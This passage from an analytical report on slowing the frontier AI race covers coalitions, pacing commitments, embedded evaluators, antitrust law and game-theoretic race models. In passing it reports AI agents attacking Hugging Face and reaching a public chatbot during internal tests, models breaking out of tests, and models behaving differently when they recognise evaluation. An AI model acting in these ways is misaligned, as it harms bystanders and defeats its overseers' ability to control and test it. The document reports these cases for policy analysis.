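Supporters can reply that a coalition doesn't need to match this spending because it would have to train only one good model, whereas the five companies compete with one another and build many of their data centres to serve customers. The largest cluster of 2028 would cost about 3 per cent of what those companies plan to spend in 2026. Leicht says the richer democracies could together afford even $500 billion.

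But one cluster and one training run would not keep a project at the frontier. Leading laboratories may carry out several large runs a year, in addition to failed experiments. The Blueprint's cost projections may also be too low. It puts the largest run of 2026 at about $1.15 billion, while Amodei had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion. China's experience suggests that clever methods may not make up for less computing. In October 2025, by the Blueprint's count, China had about three times as much AI computing as the G7 countries other than the United States, yet its best model was still well behind the best American one in November 2026.

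The European part of the plan is also late. The EU didn't invite bids for the gigafactories until July 2026, and Brookings expects the first to open around mid-2028. Five gigafactories would together have at least 500,000 chips, about a sixth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. He expects the price of such a project to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would bring it to about $600 billion by December 2026.

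A coalition would have to buy most of its chips from American companies. Leicht doubts that Washington, after restricting Fable because of its cyber abilities, would let Nvidia supply foreigners with the chips to build an equivalent. The coalition would also need American coding assistants at first. Washington could cut off the chips and the assistants, impose tariffs or share less intelligence. Brookings points out that the State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica, which asks countries to choose sides, is broad enough to cover an independent project with no link to China.

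Leicht concludes that the project probably won't happen, because no treasury would borrow for something with no clear way to earn the money back. He thinks governments would have to treat it like a warplane, which they buy for security, not profit. The suspension makes that argument easier to understand, but no group of governments has offered that kind of money.

### Buying power and scarce inputs

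Brookings proposes that the coalition stop trying to match the leaders at everything and use its governments' purchasing power. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to AI from the coalition's suppliers, those companies could count on €20 billion a year in orders, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Governments would still have to find AI worth buying, but much of the money is already in their budgets.

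The most promising products are AI systems for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where a buyer may care more about who controls the system than about its price. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Europe and South Korea could supply industrial data, memory chips and customers. The coalition would adapt American or Chinese models where that was safe and cheap. It could not compete with China on price in ordinary robotics, since China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Joint purchasing reduces dependence on the United States but does not end it, because Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

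Some middle powers also control inputs that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea is a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. Controlling one such input costs far less than building a frontier model. Winter-Levy finds that this kind of control is useful in almost every future, and most useful if AI advances quickly and cheap models fall far behind the best ones. In that case, Washington would have the most reason to restrict access, and an ally would need something to bargain with. If cheap models keep up, most countries can manage without frontier models.

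Advisers to middle powers disagree about how to use these inputs. Leicht thinks a coalition building its own model would have to threaten to withhold machines or memory until Washington agreed to share chips. Brookings warns that threats would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. Withholding exports can also destroy the coalition's leverage by pushing buyers to find other suppliers. South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Washington also has some control over these inputs, because American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

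Leicht would first try a friendlier bargain, in which allies build data centres for American AI companies and in return get every model that American customers get. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, because the companies would then lobby for their foreign partners. The June suspension suggests that this protection is limited, since Anthropic objected publicly to the order but obeyed it the same day.

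### Pressing the leaders to accept limits

Middle powers can also call for limits on frontier AI, which costs much less than building a model. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It asks companies for mandatory pre-release tests and independent evaluation, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes agreed levels of capability. The leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore were among the first 22 to endorse it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among those 22.

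The call is not binding. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to back it with economic pressure. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members would admit AI products to their markets only if the developers accepted testing and independent audits. This could work on American companies that want foreign revenue, and access to the European market has already changed how large technology companies behave. It would have less effect on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would also fail if the US government kept the best models at home, because other countries can't threaten to shut out products they aren't allowed to buy.

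Countries can also gain influence by hosting negotiations and writing the first draft of the rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) notes that the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were voluntary in 2019 and had become a baseline for the G20 by 2024. This is good evidence that middle powers can spread general principles, but a limit on training would require much more from the two leaders.

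A more practical role for middle powers may be to help Washington and Beijing check on each other. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* says that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China, and suggests that other countries could provide independent evaluators and neutral inspectors. A coalition with its own frontier project would find this harder, since its inspectors would be examining its competitors' secrets.

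### Whether another project would calm the race

Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible public project would compete for scarce researchers and so push companies to behave better. It would also be free of shareholders who want quick profits. But it would have its own reasons to hurry, since its founders would be spending public money to catch up while they think they still can. In some formal models of AI races, adding a competitor makes every developer take more risks.

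A coalition near the frontier would also change what an agreement between the United States and China could achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by those two countries alone might gain a couple of years, but it would gain only six months if a coalition were six months behind them. The two countries would then have to take the coalition into account, which would give its members the influence they want. But the deal would need a third party, made up of governments that might disagree with one another.

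The project might also never get that close. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that recursive self-improvement could keep widening the leader's advantage. A coalition that started late would then have little influence over the leaders, though its models could still be dangerous if someone stole them.

Its founders could reduce these risks by promising at the start to stop at a stated level of capability if Washington and Beijing did the same, and by admitting foreign inspectors from the first day. A new public project could accept such terms more easily than a company with investors and customers. Abecassis and colleagues make responsible development one of the partnership's goals but don't propose a capability level at which it would stop.

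## Coordination among AI companies

The companies that build frontier AI could slow their own race without waiting for a treaty between governments. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Companies have tried or proposed six mechanisms, most of which meet at most one of these two requirements.

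| Mechanism | What a company gives up | Who can see whether it complies | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading by example | Some time or revenue | Staff, customers and readers of its published reports | It may lose recruits and customers |
| A conditional safety commitment | The freedom to go ahead before its safeguards are ready | Mainly the company itself | Bad publicity, unless it rewrites the promise first |
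| A promise to stop and assist a rival | Its own attempt to build AGI | Anyone could see it stop, but the company judges when the promise applies | Nothing |
| Shared standards | The freedom to choose its own tests and thresholds | Other companies, if all of them measure in the same way | Nothing, unless a law or contract adds a penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy | The evaluators | They can publish what they find |
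| Agreed speed limits | Weeks or months of faster progress | Evaluators or a regulator with access to internal work | Nothing under a voluntary limit; a regulator could block the model under a legal one |

### Promises that companies make alone

Amodei calls leading by example the "race to the top". A company adopts a safety practice and shows that it can still succeed commercially, which pressures others to do the same. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

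He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race to superintelligence too, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards inadequate. Mark Zuckerberg argues that the market already gives developers a strong reason to fix their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product, as Clubic reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a bystander, in July were taking part in an internal test, so no customer had a chance to reject them.

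A conditional safety commitment is more definite, because the company promises to stop at a stated level of danger until its safeguards catch up. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted that rule, it would bind at most one of them, and none in a close race. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has similarly allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies can reply that pausing alone might only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

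OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would remove a competitor at the most dangerous point in the race, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough and shared its values. OpenAI has never stopped competing with Anthropic, although in January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that developers "must continue to compete commercially" while agreeing on common standards.

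### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Axios reported in August that the pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based partly on TechCrunch's reporting, connects this pause with a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The pause did not hold OpenAI back for long, as by the end of November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated as high in self-improvement, according to Diario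 TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay and that it could last longer. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models.

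A six-week delay would offset only a small part of the recent acceleration. METR, one of the research groups that examined the Hugging Face incident, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a company works at exactly twice its old speed and stops completely for six weeks of the year. In the remaining 46 weeks it does what used to take 92, so it still makes 77 per cent more progress than in a full year at the old speed. A delay in pretraining slows progress less than a complete stop, because other research continues.

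Each company set the length of its own pause independently of what its rivals did. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing could not have caught the fault behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before its release, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the July incident supports it.

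On 12 September Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders may see and what they may tell the public.

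Anthropic began giving METR access in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thought the removal was justified. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's November finding for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI, so the public has to trust METR's reading of it.

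METR has more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations and also runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. A group of evaluators wants a stricter rule that would also bar them from having other significant business with that company.

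OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The other two are Transluce and Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers these credible partners but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

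None of these evaluators can stop a training run. They can warn the company and then the public, so a company that cares little about its reputation could ignore them.

### Shared standards and speed limits

Companies can stop at the same point only if they measure capability the same way. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with thresholds that a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model. They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests.

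Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. If the model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub> to the *N* pieces that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it used its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify the numbers. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

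Amodei wants the government to enforce them. In June he asked for mandatory tests and for government power to block a model's release, as with a new aircraft. The second part of his pacing essay, published hours before OpenAI's, extends the idea to training and to the use of models inside the company. Diario TI lists its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
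- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not propose values for the thresholds.

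The waiting period is the clearest limit on speed. Without one, a new model could start work on its successor immediately, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last. If development otherwise took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself about 26. Real development takes much longer, so for now even a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle only moderately, and the older model could keep helping in the meantime. The limit would matter most if AI began to build its successors in days or weeks. It would not restrict how much better each generation could be. A company might also avoid the wait by making several improvements, each too small for the new model to count as "much more capable".

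In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the more basic objection that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator could end up approving companies that continue dangerously. Amodei accepts that Anthropic's 14 days are far fewer than he recommends for the law. He describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

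### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and identified five conditions that make cooperation between them more likely.

| Condition | What it requires | The situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | Weak. Embedded evaluators have only just begun work |
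| Shared upside | The companies gain a lot if they all cooperate | Partly met. Amodei, Altman and Musk all support pacing, but Zuckerberg has not endorsed it |
| Low exposure | A company that is careful alone loses little | Weak. Only a few months usually separate the American laboratories |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by racing while others are careful | Weak. A better model brings in revenue and can help build the next one |
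| Shared downside | All the companies suffer if none cooperates | Stronger than in 2019. Models from several companies have broken out of tests, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry |

Google's position is unclear. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who endorsed a version of Amodei's proposal within hours, but Outlook India says DeepMind does not support an industry slowdown.

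The five conditions correspond to the quantities in the stag hunt. Trust is the probability *p* that the other side holds back, and the other four conditions are the payoffs. In the earlier example, *p* had to be above one half. If the payoff from being careful alone were 1.5 instead of 1, a *p* above one third would be enough. A penalty that reduced the payoff from racing alone from 3 to 2 would have the same effect. Evaluators can raise trust, but a government would probably have to impose the penalty.

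### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may still delay its own model if it makes that decision independently. Rivals may also share technical safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally exchange details of cyber threats and defences, because these differ from information about prices, output or business plans. Shared safety tests would probably be lawful for the same reason if each company decided for itself what to do with the results.

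A promise by several companies not to train a stronger model before a certain date looks much more like a cartel. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and then at its motive. He thinks the laboratories should have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law allows restrictions necessary to a legitimate joint project.

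Lawrence's argument would face a difficult precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. It held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Agreements can also break the law by making products less safe. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required.

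*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that customers have already sued the four companies, accusing them of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paid subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and several executives' public support for the same essay is weak evidence of one.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Current and former officials were sceptical, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.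 Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

US antitrust law gives AI companies more room to agree on shared tests than on a limit to the pace of development. The Justice Department can review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, but private plaintiffs could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, mainly to joint research and standard-setting. To protect a coordinated slowdown fully under US law, Congress would have to pass a law that also covered private suits. Such a law could allow agreements on capability thresholds and waiting periods, exclude agreements on prices or customers, and require a government agency to approve and supervise each agreement. It would not protect the companies from European competition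 law.

Amodei's November proposal avoids much of this difficulty. If a regulator sets the waiting period, each company can comply without an agreement with its rivals. The companies would still need an exemption to set joint limits before Congress acted.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics including Doctorow and Horowitz (2026) argue that pacing would protect the companies already in front. A joint slowdown could keep the leaders in their current order while they kept earning money from existing models. It could also reduce what they had to spend to stay ahead. Rules based on the leaders' own methods could keep out newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext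 for building a cartel.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company has since listed on Nasdaq. Its lobbying also makes critics suspicious. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe.

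Unlike that draft, the proposal in Amodei's November essay would leave states free to pass stricter laws, keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and exempt smaller companies, which could go on catching up while the leaders waited. If Anthropic is ahead, it has the most to lose from a limit that applies only at the frontier. A company can also profit from a safety rule that is still necessary, so its motives don't show whether the danger is real.

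The critics' case is strongest against a private agreement in which the leaders choose the thresholds and decide who has met them. A public regulator would remove part of the leaders' advantage, especially if smaller companies had a say in its tests. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would still have to pay for the same audits and observe the same waiting periods as the leaders, probably with much less revenue.

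## Whether self-interested rivals would hold back

Every plan for slowing the race relies on companies or governments holding back even though they care mainly about their own profits or security. Many supporters of racing think no rational competitor would do so. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes this view, quotes one such supporter, who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Simple payoff tables can't settle the dispute, because whoever makes one decides how the outcomes rank. More detailed models derive the ranking from other quantities, such as how much speed a developer gains by being careless and how likely a disaster is.

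### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

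A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, so it also loses ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

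More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because ability then matters more relative to carelessness. The table gives the formulas' results for μ = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

| Enmity | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
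|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and favouring research methods in which carelessness gains little. In their model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. With the importance of ability (μ) set at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

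These percentages are not forecasts, and two of the assumptions behind them make recklessness more likely. One is that a team never regards a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory, although a disaster might kill everyone. The other is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one.

### What rivals learn about each other

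In this model, the teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's ability. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leading team needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, so it takes fewer risks when its lead is larger. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 produces an 80 per cent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.8 a 20 per cent risk. This supports Anthropic's claim that a comfortable lead makes AI safer. But the model assigns the lead at random, whereas a real country or company has to race for it.

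Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states competing to introduce a dangerous new military technology. They found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. They also explain that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because states compete harder when they discover they are close and less when they discover they are far apart. The same benchmark results could therefore calm the rivalry between the United States and China but intensify it among the American companies, which are closer together.

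A state that is behind might also use a technology before anyone has made it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard will do this while still behind only if it is capable and the rivals are more than moderately hostile to each other.

The leader may be able to persuade a self-interested rival to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Amodei's 2024 plan included a similar offer to China, but his 2026 plan does not.

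### Racing and pacing when safety research moves on

Real developers can watch one another and change speed. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published twelve days after Amodei called for pacing. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), which sets how fast their capabilities grow. A safety threshold, the level of AI that alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1.

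There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a yearly risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns exp(α*A* − β*B*) a year. Its profit therefore rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

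Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level advance at the same speed as the threshold, *g*. Under pacing, if one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides when to slow down and wait.

Suppose the hazard has the same value everywhere above the threshold. If a firm slows from full speed to *g* while its rival keeps racing, it loses (1 − *g*)α of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, it gets (1 − *g*)β of that back, so it loses only (1 − *g*)(α − β). These two costs are the cutoffs in the paper's main result:

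- When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not, because either firm could earn more by racing.
- When the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- When the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

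For example, let *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and the discount rate *r* = 0.3, so the firms value profit a year from now about a quarter less than profit today. They start level at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. Pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 5 to each firm. Racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ), or 1/(0.1 + λ), where λ is the hazard.

| Yearly hazard | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | Which patterns are equilibria |
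|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Both |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing |

The two columns of values compare only joint racing with joint pacing, so they show why the lower cutoff is 0.1 but not why racing remains an equilibrium up to 0.25. The upper cutoff comes from the paper's analysis of what one firm can gain by slowing down alone.

At a hazard of 0.15, the firms face a stag hunt. Both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race no matter what. At 0.05, both do better by racing, so there is no dilemma for an agreement to solve. Neither case is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm can see the other speed up and do the same.

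The public may still want restraint when the firms do not. A hazard of 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year and a 39 per cent chance over ten years. If the firms race forever, disaster is eventually certain. They accept this risk because they discount the future and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm to society.

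Faster safety research helps by reducing what firms lose by waiting. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and at a hazard of 0.15 only the pacing equilibrium would remain. But if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily as the firms move further above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety improves. In that case, more patient firms are more likely to pace because they give more weight to the greater dangers ahead.

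Pacing also has to start early. When the hazard is 0.15 and both firms are already above the threshold, the paper's formulas imply that they prefer a joint pause to racing only if safety would catch up in less than about a year. If catching up took longer, they would give up too much growth while still facing the danger.

Cooperation between the firms would not always make the public safer. The paper shows that, with the example's numbers and a hazard of 0.15, the firms could do even better by taking long turns at risky development than by pacing. Each would hold back during the other's turn because it expected one of its own. A regulator that looked only for cooperation might approve such an arrangement.

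### When a firm can hide its progress

A developer may use a model for months before the public sees it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn of it only on deployment. To deter cheating, each firm threatens to race forever if it sees the other break the pattern. A longer lag weakens this threat, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds.

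In the example, a firm that secretly races gains half a year of full-speed progress for every year it stays undetected. At a hazard of 0.15, cheating that goes undetected for *L* years is worth 10 − 6exp(−0.1*L*), compared with 5 for pacing. The firms can therefore sustain pacing only if cheating is detected within about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.11, the limit is about four months. Below 0.1, they cannot sustain pacing however quickly cheating is detected, while above 0.25 they can do so however long detection takes. Joint racing remains a possible outcome with any detection lag, even when the hazard is high.

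This version assumes that hidden models create neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test, so the assumption about risk is doubtful. If hidden models are also dangerous, cheating is somewhat less attractive than the formula implies, because the firm takes on the risk before it earns anything.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress, but the evaluators would have to tell rivals enough about a company's capabilities for them to respond. Anthropic has held back much of METR's evidence, so the present arrangement only partly meets this condition.

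However, fast detection does not always help. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and studies firms that cannot restart once they stop.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress, neither firm races forever. One firm can stop at that point because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a very long delay, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain.

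The outcome also depends on trust, meaning the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At moderate trust, though, each firm would prefer to stop second. If a firm knows it will soon hear that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting, so both may wait. Faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop, until detection is fast enough to make stopping safe again. If the firms agreed to stop on the same day, neither would have to go first.

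These results are compatible with the finding that teams are safest when uninformed. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about ability, which a team can use to judge how hard it has to race, while Fudenberg and Koh consider information about conduct, which lets a firm respond to what its rival does. An inspector might provide much of the benefit with less of the danger by confirming that a company was keeping to an agreed limit without publishing its exact capabilities.

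### When a moratorium serves a government's own interest

RAND has published models that reach different conclusions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider the returns that states earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

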